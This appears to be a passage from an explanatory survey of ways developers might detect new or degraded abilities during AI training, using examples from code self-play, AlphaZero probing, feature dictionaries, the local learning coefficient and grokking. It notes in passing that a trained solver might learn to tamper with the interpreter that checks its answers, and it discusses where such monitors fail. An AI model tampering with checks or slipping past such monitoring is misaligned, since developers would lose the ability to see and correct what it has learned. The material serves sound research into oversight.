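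A broader validation score, which averaged several kinds of problem, hid even that collapse. When the filter let through 40% of bad programs, the score was 32.9%, slightly above its value before training, and it fell below that value only when the filter let through 70%. A developer who relied on the average would have concluded that the model had learned little, when it had lost almost all its ability on the task it was practising.

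This gap is the closest thing to an early warning among the measurements in these self-play studies. But Pu and colleagues compared late results from seven separate runs, so the gap appeared at a lower error rate, which does not prove that it appears earlier within a run. Part of the increase may also come from programs that crash or give varying outputs, since these have no reliable right answer for the solver to find.

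Another of their runs used a perfect filter for 150 steps and then let through 5% of bad programs. Accuracy kept pace with the unaltered run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% in the unaltered run. The gap could have given more than 200 steps of warning if it had widened soon after the filter changed, but the published results for this run cover only accuracy. The run also shows that a 5% error rate can be more harmful than the main comparison suggested.

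The gap between reward and true accuracy cannot detect every collapse. When Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver for true accuracy and removed the filter entirely, accuracy on the Python test still fell to less than 1%. The reward and true accuracy are the same number in that case, so there is no gap to measure. Counting how many proposed programs crash or give varying outputs would check the filter more directly.

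Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, tried to measure whether the problems themselves still had anything to teach. Their measure, epiplexity, estimates how much reusable structure a model of limited size can learn from a set of data. They trained a model on the problems and added up how much better it became at predicting each piece of text:

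$$\sum_i \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

Here $P_i(Z_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th piece of text before learning from it, and $P_M(Z_i)$ is the probability it gives after training. If the probability rises from one eighth to one half, that piece contributes two bits. Text that is already easy to predict and random text with no pattern the model can learn both contribute almost nothing.

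Liu and colleagues applied this to nine iterations of Absolute Zero training with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives their results for induction.

| Iteration | Solver's reward | Epiplexity (thousands of bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.296 | 75.7 |
| 2 | −0.282 | 76.7 |
| 3 | −0.273 | 458.9 |
| 4 | −0.227 | 459.6 |
| 5 | −0.157 | 76.5 |
| 6 | −0.197 | 76.7 |
| 7 | −0.188 | 462.1 |
| 8 | −0.188 | 77.2 |
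| 9 | −0.150 | 474.3 |

The reward rose fairly steadily while epiplexity fluctuated. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward alone is not enough to tell whether self-play is still producing useful problems. On abduction tasks, the solver's reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941 while the proposer's fell from −0.152 to −0.458, although they describe rewards as rising for all three kinds of task.

The swings are less informative than they look. Every value in the table is close to either 76 or 460, a pattern that a gradual loss of useful problems would be unlikely to produce. The method may be the cause. It takes the result from whichever pass through the data gives the best overall compression, so a small change in the data could switch the pass and change the value sharply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and they do not show that epiplexity fell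 before accuracy did. The measure also requires training a model on every batch of problems, so using it to detect changes would take a lot of compute even if it worked.

Entropy is much easier to record but hard to interpret. Chae and colleagues found that it fell during Absolute Zero training, and it also fell in Singh's ten successful runs. Entropy falls as a model's choices become more consistent, which tends to happen both when the model becomes good at something and when it gets stuck in a bad habit.

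### From detecting decline to detecting new ability

These measurements detect decline more directly than new ability. A falling score against a random player means an agent has got worse at something it could do before, and a widening gap between reward and accuracy means training is reinforcing wrong answers. A rising score is more ambiguous, because the agent may have learned a new skill or become more reliable at an old one.

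Chae and colleagues used a test that helps distinguish the two. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, it equals

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model's score for a single attempt can rise sharply without a capability jump. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the trained model in 60%. The score has risen twelvefold, but the original model could already solve the problem, with a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

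On programming and mathematics benchmarks, the self-play models did better than the original models when given few attempts. The originals did better when given many, but that difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly made existing solutions more likely, and they argue mathematically that it cannot produce solutions to which the original model assigns zero probability. They tested only models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

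The mathematical argument is less reassuring than it may seem, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in ten, the original model could technically have produced it, but nobody would have seen it do so. A more useful test for monitoring is whether the original model succeeds within a practical number of attempts. If it fails 1,000 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.3%.

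Self-play could supply the problems for such a test. A developer could take new problems that the current solver gets right, give each one to the original model 1,000 times, and have people examine those it never solves. No one would need to name the new skill beforehand. Chae and colleagues ran a similar test by giving proposed problems to the original model, but they used eight attempts per problem and reported average success rates, which could hide a few problems that only the trained model could solve. The test would still miss any new ability that the proposed problems don't exercise, such as a way of tampering with the interpreter that checks the answers.

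## AlphaZero: tracking chess concepts inside the network

Match results and test problems measure what an agent does. Developers can also examine activity inside the network for signs of what it has learned. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) did this for DeepMind's self-taught chess program over one million training steps. They measured which familiar chess ideas they could read from the network, and when and in which layer each became readable.

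AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a chess position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero trains on self-play games and uses no human games. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the final result of each game.

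### From a position to a probe score

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety and mobility. The team added 116 functions of its own. Because each concept was a function, a program could label positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess.

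The team ran the same positions through saved checkpoints and recorded the activity in each of the network's 20 blocks. For concepts with a range of values, the probe estimates the concept *c* as a weighted sum of the activity values *z*:

$$\hat c = \sum_i w_i z_i + b$$

Fitting chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The network itself does not change. McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe for every concept, block and checkpoint, using up to 100,000 positions, and scored it on about 30,000 others:

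$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat c)^2}{\sum (c - \bar c)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average $\bar c$ scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

In this invented example, a layer has only two activity values and the concept is White's material lead in pawns. The probe is fitted without a penalty to positions A to D and scored on positions E to H. The control is an untrained network.

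| Position | Lead | Trained activity | Estimate | Untrained activity | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| C | −2 | (0, 1) | −2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | −0.5 |
| E | 5 | (2, 0) | 6 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| F | −3 | (0, 2) | −4 | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| G | 1 | (3, 4) | 1 | (2, 1) | 3.5 |
| H | 1 | (2, 3) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

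The best fit is $3z_1 - 2z_2$ for the trained network and $2z_1 - 0.5$ for the untrained one. The leads in E to H average 1, and their squared distances from that average add up to 32. The squared errors add up to 3 for the trained network and 25 for the untrained one, so the scores are 0.91 and 0.22. Even random parameters preserve some information about the board, so only the difference, 0.69, is evidence of learning.

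McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input and to random labels. The input control matters for a concept such as material, because a material count is just a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, and a probe could recover it before the network had learned anything.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues used another control when they probed a version of AlphaZero trained on the board game Hex. They scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in the game. They then subtracted a probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones.

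### What AlphaZero learned, and when

McGrath and colleagues plotted the probe's score for each concept at every checkpoint and depth, in what they call a what–when–where plot. For many concepts, scores stayed low throughout the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose quickly with depth over the early blocks and levelled off by about the tenth.

These plots show when a concept became readable. To see which concepts were related to the network's evaluation of a position, the team fitted a separate model that predicted the value output from six Stockfish concepts. A concept's weight in this model shows how much it contributes to the prediction. The table lists those weights and the probe scores alongside the opening moves the network favoured.

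| Training steps | Concepts | Opening moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | Material and space have weights distinguishable from zero | All about equally likely |
| After 8,000 | King safety, mobility and threats have small but distinguishable weights | All about equally likely |
| 25,000 | Material's importance is still increasing | Popular first moves begin to spread |
| About 32,000 | King safety and mobility weights grow substantially; many probe scores rise sharply | Rapid change under way |
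| 60,000 | | Four standard replies to 1. e4 have 80% of the probability, up from 20% |
| 128,000 | Relative piece values are close to those in chess books | Gradual refinement |

The opening move 1. e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, became established within 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. In the same period, one continuation, 2. d4, became popular and then almost disappeared.

Other preferences depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, two of four training runs gave one of Black's main replies about 90% probability, and the other two runs gave another main reply about the same. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. An alarm based on one run's openings could therefore go off in the next run even if the two runs were about equally skilled.

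Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which Kramnik thought had only a crude grasp of material. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Kramnik attributed the difference mainly to a better understanding of king safety, which could not have been inferred from the rating.

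His assessment agrees with the order in the table, and he reached it without a list of concepts to check. But the assessment required an expert who could explain the play of a very strong program, in a game that people have studied for centuries.

### Did the network change before its play?

Material had a measurable weight more than 20,000 steps before opening play changed. That gap probably overstates the warning time, because a grasp of material would show elsewhere in the game before it showed in the openings. The network probably stopped giving away pieces much earlier than its openings changed, but McGrath and colleagues did not date when this happened.

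King safety and mobility give no clear warning either. Their weights became detectable before the openings changed, but grew substantially only around 32,000 steps, after the openings had begun to change. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had by then acquired the concepts it needed to recognise good openings. That is plausible, but it rests on two sets of curves bending at about the same time. The dates for concepts are also coarse. Most are doublings, such as 16,000 and 32,000 steps, which suggests that the team measured at those intervals. A change first seen at 32,000 steps could therefore have started soon after 16,000.

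The opening preferences in the table come from the network alone, but AlphaZero normally searches before it moves. Search can find a good move to which the network gives a low probability.

Lovering and colleagues tested this difference in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They ran probes and behavioural tests on 21 checkpoints. One concept was the bridge, where two pieces can be linked in two ways, so if the opponent blocks one, the player can take the other. In the behavioural test, the player wins by making the right reply and loses otherwise.

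The program with search began passing such tests earlier in training than the network alone did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them, which makes sense because the network learns by imitating the search. A developer who probed only the network would therefore have detected the full program's abilities late.

They did find one early sign in the outputs. The score of the correct move started to rise relative to the other moves before the success rate on the tests improved, about halfway through training. Recording the scores of moves that an agent doesn't yet choose takes little compute (all the experiments in the study took only about 24 GPU hours), but the developer has to know which move to watch.

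### Readable but unused

A probe can find information that has no effect on the agent's actions. In the example above, the probe reads $3z_1 - 2z_2$. Suppose the next layer uses only $2z_1 + 3z_2$. Adding (3, −2) to the activity raises the probe's estimate by 13 pawns but changes the next layer's input by 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0. The probe would still score 0.91 even if the information it reads never affected a move.

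Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which adjusts for unequal combinations of pieces, may be a real case in AlphaZero. It could be read from the network's early blocks but not from the last one. Its weight in predicting the value output rose slightly at 32,000 steps and quickly returned to about zero.

Even a large weight shows only a correlation. To test whether the network uses a concept, a developer would have to alter the corresponding activity and see whether the move changes. Other influences can also override an internal calculation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors override look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open program trained in the same way as AlphaZero.

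A falling probe score is just as ambiguous. AlphaZero's activity at first became more closely related to Stockfish's formula for threats, then less so as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero had probably come to assess threats differently from Stockfish, and is unlikely to have stopped assessing them.

A probe's largest errors can point to something outside the concept it was built to detect. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of errors in a probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could win Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish handles such exchanges through its search, so the team suspects that AlphaZero's network had learned to look ahead a little. They found this pattern without looking for it, but only because they had started from a related concept.

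### Concepts nobody had named

Most probe scores stopped rising halfway through the network, which suggests that the human concepts described only its earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that needs no labels to break the network's activity into recurring patterns. Most of the patterns it found in later layers remain unexplained.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They proceeded as follows:

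1. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart and selected positions in which the versions preferred different moves.
2. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with several worse ones.
3. They looked for a direction in the network's activity that distinguished the preferred continuation from the others.
4. They collected other positions in which the same direction made the same distinction, to serve as examples of the concept.

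For a preferred continuation with activity $z_t^+$ at step *t* and a worse one with activity $z_t^-$, the basic calculation is

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for all } t$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute weights favours a direction that involves few activity values. (As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so the working version presumably requires a margin.)

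Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each candidate, they looked for a late checkpoint that still agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the example positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the remaining candidates, they trained the checkpoint on some of the examples and used the rest to test whether it improved more than a checkpoint trained on random positions. Brief training on a few examples improved the checkpoint as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play did.

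The other filter kept a concept only if activity patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

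| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. They improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes split this way would give at least 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without studying the solutions. The players may also have simply learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

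In one puzzle, AlphaZero lures a pawn forward and later gives up its queen for two lesser pieces and a long-term advantage. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what this had in common with other examples of the same concept. A developer would face the same difficulty with an alarm that produces examples but no description and, unlike the researchers, would probably have no world champion to consult.

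The full method needs a search tree that ranks good and bad continuations, and hide-and-seek agents do not have one. But its first step, finding situations in which two checkpoints choose differently, would work for many agents. In hide-and-seek, a developer could have given an old and a new seeker the same situations and reviewed those where their actions differed most. Around the time box surfing began, these might have included situations where a seeker stands on a locked ramp beside a loose box.

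### Comparing learned features between checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders, used in recent research on language models, offer another way to find changes without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activity vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each feature only after it has been learned, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

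Comparing dictionaries between checkpoints is difficult because feature 900 in one may be unrelated to feature 900 in another. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and matches features by how similarly they respond to the same text. It accepts a match if the similarity is at least 0.5 and records when features appear and how long they last. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. Some features that seem new may therefore be old ones that failed to match, which would give a developer false alarms.

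A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints, with a separate output vector for each feature at each checkpoint. If a feature's vectors have lengths $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$, its relative strength in the old checkpoint is

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{old}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that, when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, a value near 0.5 means both versions share the feature and a value near 1 means only the original has it. A feature with length 0.1 in the original and 1.9 in the fine-tuned version scores 0.05, so it is almost entirely new. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions tuned by reinforcement learning and by imitating examples.

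*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from the initial training of language models. One feature responded to the word ending "-ists". Its relative effect fell from 0.45 after a billion tokens (pieces of text) of training to 0.41 after 4 billion and 0.14 after 286 billion. A developer could list features whose relative effect rises during training and examine those first.

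In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used one fixed dictionary of features to track a small language model across 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Most of the change involved about ten features. The features that grew stronger were mainly for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and other layout elements. Du and colleagues call the change gradual, although about 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

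They tested whether these features mattered by adding them to the original model's activity. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Feature tracking had shown that an apparent leap in mathematics was mostly a change in presentation, which would have been useful to know during the run. Much longer training did produce a modest improvement in reasoning.

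The method found no dramatic new ability, but the run probably contained none, so the result does not show how well the method would detect a jump. Du and colleagues also trained their dictionary on activity from all the checkpoints, including the last. During a live run, a developer would have to retrain the dictionary as new checkpoints arrived, or keep an old one and monitor how much of the new activity it failed to reconstruct. A sudden rise in that error might signal an unfamiliar feature, but it could also come from unfamiliar inputs.

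All these methods depend on the choice of inputs, because a feature shows up only in situations that activate it. Hide-and-seek scenes collected before box surfing might include no seeker on top of a box. A developer would do better to collect recent episodes and run both the old and new checkpoints on them. Because the inputs would be the same, any difference in activity would come from the networks.

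## A gridworld agent: measuring complexity as strategies change

A probe can detect only a concept chosen in advance, and a learned feature shows up only on inputs that activate it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) can be estimated without a list of concepts. It is a single number that measures the effective complexity of a trained network, and researchers estimate it by changing the network's parameters slightly and recording how much its performance suffers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) tracked the LLC of a simulated mouse as it learned to find cheese, and found that the LLC rose sharply when the mouse changed strategy. This makes the LLC a candidate for detecting strategies nobody has named. It could give advance warning only if it changes before the behaviour does.

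### Regret and effective complexity

Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the agent's own. If $R(w)$ is the expected return of an agent with parameters $w$, its regret is

$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$$

An agent that averages 0.7 when the best possible average is 0.9 has a regret of 0.2.

Two agents with the same regret can differ in how precisely their parameters have to be set. To measure this, take all the nearby parameter settings whose regret is higher than the agent's by less than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and call their total volume $V(\varepsilon)$. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor it follows

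$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples, each with two parameters, using a loss (a measure of error) in place of regret. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero. In that case $\lambda$ is only 1/4, so dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10,000 reduces the area only tenfold.

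In simple statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is usually much lower, because many changes to the parameters leave the network's behaviour the same. A mouse that always moves up or left can tolerate more change to its parameters than one that has to locate the cheese, so it should have a lower LLC.

### Why a worse policy can win for a while

Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that the LLC comes from, describes an idealised learner that gives every possible parameter setting a probability and updates all the probabilities after each episode, instead of adjusting a single setting. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning by making a setting's weight after $n$ episodes proportional to $e^{-nG}$, where $G$ is the setting's regret, estimated from those episodes.

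A policy's total weight depends on its regret and on how many settings produce something close to it. Settings with a regret more than about $1/n$ above the policy's own contribute little, and the volume of the rest is proportional to $(1/n)^\lambda$. The total weight is therefore roughly $e^{-nG} n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm, called the free energy, is

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \ln n$$

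The learner favours the policy with the lowest free energy. Suppose policy 1 is simple but has a higher regret, and policy 2 is better but more complex. Their free energies are equal when

$$nG_1 + \lambda_1 \ln n = nG_2 + \lambda_2 \ln n$$

With $\delta G = G_1 - G_2$ and $\delta\lambda = \lambda_2 - \lambda_1$, the switch comes at the number of episodes $n^*$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

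For example, if the simple policy has a regret of 0.01 and an LLC of 10, and the complex policy has a regret of zero and an LLC of 30, then $\delta\lambda/\delta G$ is 20/0.01 = 2,000, and $n^*$ is about 19,800.

| Episodes | Free energy of the simple policy | Free energy of the complex policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 135 | 256 |
| 19,800 | 297 | 297 |
| 50,000 | 608 | 325 |

The switch is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. The odds go from about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the simple policy at 19,000 episodes to about 1,500 to 1 against it at 20,600. The task and reward stay the same throughout, and evidence accumulates at a steady rate.

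Real training follows a single set of parameters, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relationship to the idealised learner is still unknown. They used the theory to make two testable predictions. Training should pass through long plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret, and the LLC should rise during each drop.

### The mouse and the cheese

The mouse moves up, down, left or right on an 11 by 11 grid surrounded by walls. The cheese can be on any of the 121 squares and the mouse on any of the other 120, so there are 14,520 possible states. Reaching the cheese on move $T$ earns a reward of $\gamma^{T-1}$, so when $\gamma$ is 0.98, reaching it on the tenth move earns 0.83.

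The cheese starts in a random position with probability $\alpha$, the mixing parameter, and otherwise in the top-left corner. If $\alpha$ is 0, the mouse learns to go to the corner and still goes there when the researchers move the cheese. If $\alpha$ is 1, the corner has no special value, so the mouse does not develop strategies based on it.

The mouse's policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers, a type of layer common in image recognition. Each training run took about three hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and made 8,138 updates, each using 9,600 episodes. Because the gridworld has so few states, the researchers could calculate regret exactly and see what the mouse would do in every position.

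They estimated the LLC in 25 runs that differed only in random seed, with $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\gamma$ at 0.98. The table shows the three main policies in the order they appeared.

| Policy | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner-seeking | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
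| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Both predictions held. Regret stayed roughly level while the mouse followed one policy, then fell sharply as the LLC rose. Elliott and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases". The total size of the network's parameters, which is much easier to calculate, rose smoothly throughout the run.

The LLC of the drifting policy was stable enough to serve as a baseline. The next policy's average was about 17 standard deviations higher, so one measurement would probably have detected the change. The change from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking was about four standard deviations of the corner-seeking values. These standard deviations include differences between runs, so an alarm that compared each run only with its own past might do better.

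During the cheese-seeking stage, the LLC gradually fell in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was producing simpler representations of the same policy. A developer who treated every change in the LLC as a sign of a new strategy would have had a false alarm here, but an alarm triggered only by rises would not have gone off.

### No sign of advance warning

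Elliott and colleagues report that the LLC rose rapidly at the transitions in the agent's behaviour, but they did not test whether it began to rise before regret began to fall. Their theory gives no reason to expect an earlier rise, because the LLC describes the agent's current policy. The formula for $n^*$ cannot provide a warning either, because it requires the regret and LLC of a policy that the agent has not yet found.

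The formula would also have predicted the wrong time for the switch to cheese-seeking. A corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese in about 71% of the episodes where the cheese appears at random, or 42% of all episodes when $\alpha$ is 0.6. After discounting, its regret is roughly 0.37. The difference in average LLC between corner-seeking and cheese-seeking is about 202, which gives an $n^*$ of about 4,600 episodes, less than half of what the mouse experiences before its first update. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the mouse was still not seeking the cheese after 2,000 updates, or 19 million episodes. The size of the reward is also arbitrary, and making the cheese worth 10 instead of 1 would change $n^*$ without changing the best policy. The theory therefore explains why there are stages much better than it predicts when they occur.

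The timing was easier to predict from earlier runs. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to the update at which corner-seeking began:

$$-180.2 + 687.9\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, the formula gives about update 990, and its error never exceeded 9.1% across the runs used for the fit. A developer could use such a formula to decide when to test most often, but would first need many completed runs of the same task. For some settings, the mouse skipped corner-seeking.

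An alarm on the return would have detected both changes of strategy in this experiment with almost no extra computation, because regret fell at the same moments. The LLC is worth estimating only if it sometimes reveals a change that the return does not. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the two were linearly related and found that they were not. That is a weak test, because the two could still be related by a curve.

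The researchers also took mice trained on a mixture of cheese positions and estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice both have zero regret in those episodes, so the return cannot distinguish them, but the LLC often spiked or changed slope when a mouse switched from one policy to the other. This suggests that the LLC could detect a new strategy even in situations where it performs no differently from the old one, which would be very useful to a developer whose tests do not include a situation that separates the two. However, these estimates varied much more than the main ones, both within and between runs, and nobody has counted how often similar spikes occur without a change of strategy.

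### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ directly in a network with many thousands of parameters. Researchers instead take a random walk through the parameters near a checkpoint:

1. They start at the checkpoint's parameters, $w^*$.
2. At each step they add random noise, move the parameters slightly in the direction that improves performance, and pull them back towards $w^*$.
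3. They record the regret at each point and leave out the early part of the walk.
4. They average the remaining values and calculate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\overline{G} - G(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\overline{G}$ is the average regret during the walk, and $n\beta$ is a setting that determines how strongly performance guides the walk. Elliott and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 1,000, so an estimate of 28.4 means that regret rose by an average of 0.0284. Because the estimate depends only on the difference in regret, the best achievable return cancels out, so a developer could estimate the LLC for a task where nobody knows that return.

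The walk's settings need to be chosen carefully. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the walk may find better policies and in effect train the agent. Too much noise can ruin the policy, after which further disturbance makes little difference. If the walk stays too close to the checkpoint, random variation in the returns hides the change in regret.

Each estimate used five walks of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step. That makes 144 million episodes, nearly twice as many as in the whole training run. Each checkpoint's estimate took about five GPU hours, compared with three for the whole training run. Even if the five walks ran at once on separate processors, an estimate would take an hour, and training would advance by about 2,700 updates in that time, a third of the run.

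*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that needs few samples and works far from a local minimum (a point where no small change to the parameters improves performance). The LLC is defined only at such a minimum. Developers most want to know the LLC during a change of strategy, but it is hardest to interpret then because the agent is usually moving between two minima.

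### Large networks and adapting opponents

Lau and colleagues found that the sampling method was accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters, but these were linear networks, whose true LLC is known from theory. They had no true value to compare with for an ordinary image-recognition network, and they recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports estimates below the theoretical values even for simple models that fit polynomials to data. A constant bias would matter little to an alarm that looks for changes, but the bias could change as the network does.

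The theorem behind the method also has conditions that real training often breaks. The policy must vary very smoothly with the parameters. Networks built from ReLU units, including the mouse's, break this condition because each unit's output has a kink at zero. The theorem also requires that no episode earn more than the best policy would average from the same starting position. This holds on the grid, where the result of each move is never random, but fails in any game with luck, because a lucky episode can beat that average.

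Self-play adds a more basic problem because the opponent is part of the environment and changes during training. The theory allows an agent to learn from episodes played by its earlier versions, correcting for the difference by comparing how probable the old and new policies make the same actions. The environment's contribution cancels out of that comparison, but the opponent's part doesn't cancel if the opponent has changed too. Regret also depends on the opponent, so if the hiders in hide-and-seek learn to lock every box, the seekers' regret and LLC can both change while the seekers' parameters stay the same.

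A developer could reduce this problem by estimating the seekers' LLC against a frozen copy of the hiders. But frozen hiders still choose some actions at random, so luck would still affect the estimate. And because the current seekers trained against newer hiders, they might not be at a local minimum for games against the frozen ones. Elliott and colleagues could safely change the mixture of cheese positions because the policies they compared remained minima for all the mixtures they considered, but nobody has shown that policies remain minima when the opponents change.

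### Grokking and progress measures

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, offers better evidence that internal structure can form before behaviour changes. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples almost perfectly, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improves.

The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. According to Barez and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues found that a trained network did this using trigonometric identities. Nanda's group then defined progress measures, numbers calculated from the network's internals that change steadily as a mechanism forms. At earlier checkpoints, these measures showed the mechanism growing gradually while performance on new examples was still poor. The sudden improvement came once the mechanism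 was complete and the network discarded what it had memorised.

The researchers could define these measures only after reverse-engineering the finished network, and the measures do not transfer reliably to other tasks. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted them to a task in which a network judges whether two numbers are both odd or both even. One measure, restricted loss, started to fall only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the error on new examples did. In their example run, the network took more than 9,000 epochs to get from fitting the training data to 95% accuracy on new examples.

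Lin and Wang used another method to find an earlier change. They branched off copies of the run at many points, briefly altered weight decay (a pressure that shrinks the parameters), and recorded how much sooner or later each copy generalised. From about epoch 5,000, stronger weight decay consistently made the copies generalise sooner, although accuracy on new examples was still at chance. This shows that the network had changed internally some 4,000 epochs before it generalised. But the method cannot warn of a jump in advance, because the researchers had to train each copy until it generalised to see the effect.

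The LLC behaved differently in grokking than with the mouse. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) tracked it over 100 random seeds on modular addition. It peaked before the network generalised, then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed. The final solution was simpler than memorising, unlike the mouse's final policy, which was more complex than drifting. A developer therefore cannot know in advance whether a new ability will raise or lower the LLC. The peak might give some warning, but a developer could recognise it only after the LLC had started to fall, and the paper did not measure how much time would then remain before the network generalised. A simpler measure of the loss function's curvature peaked at about the same time.

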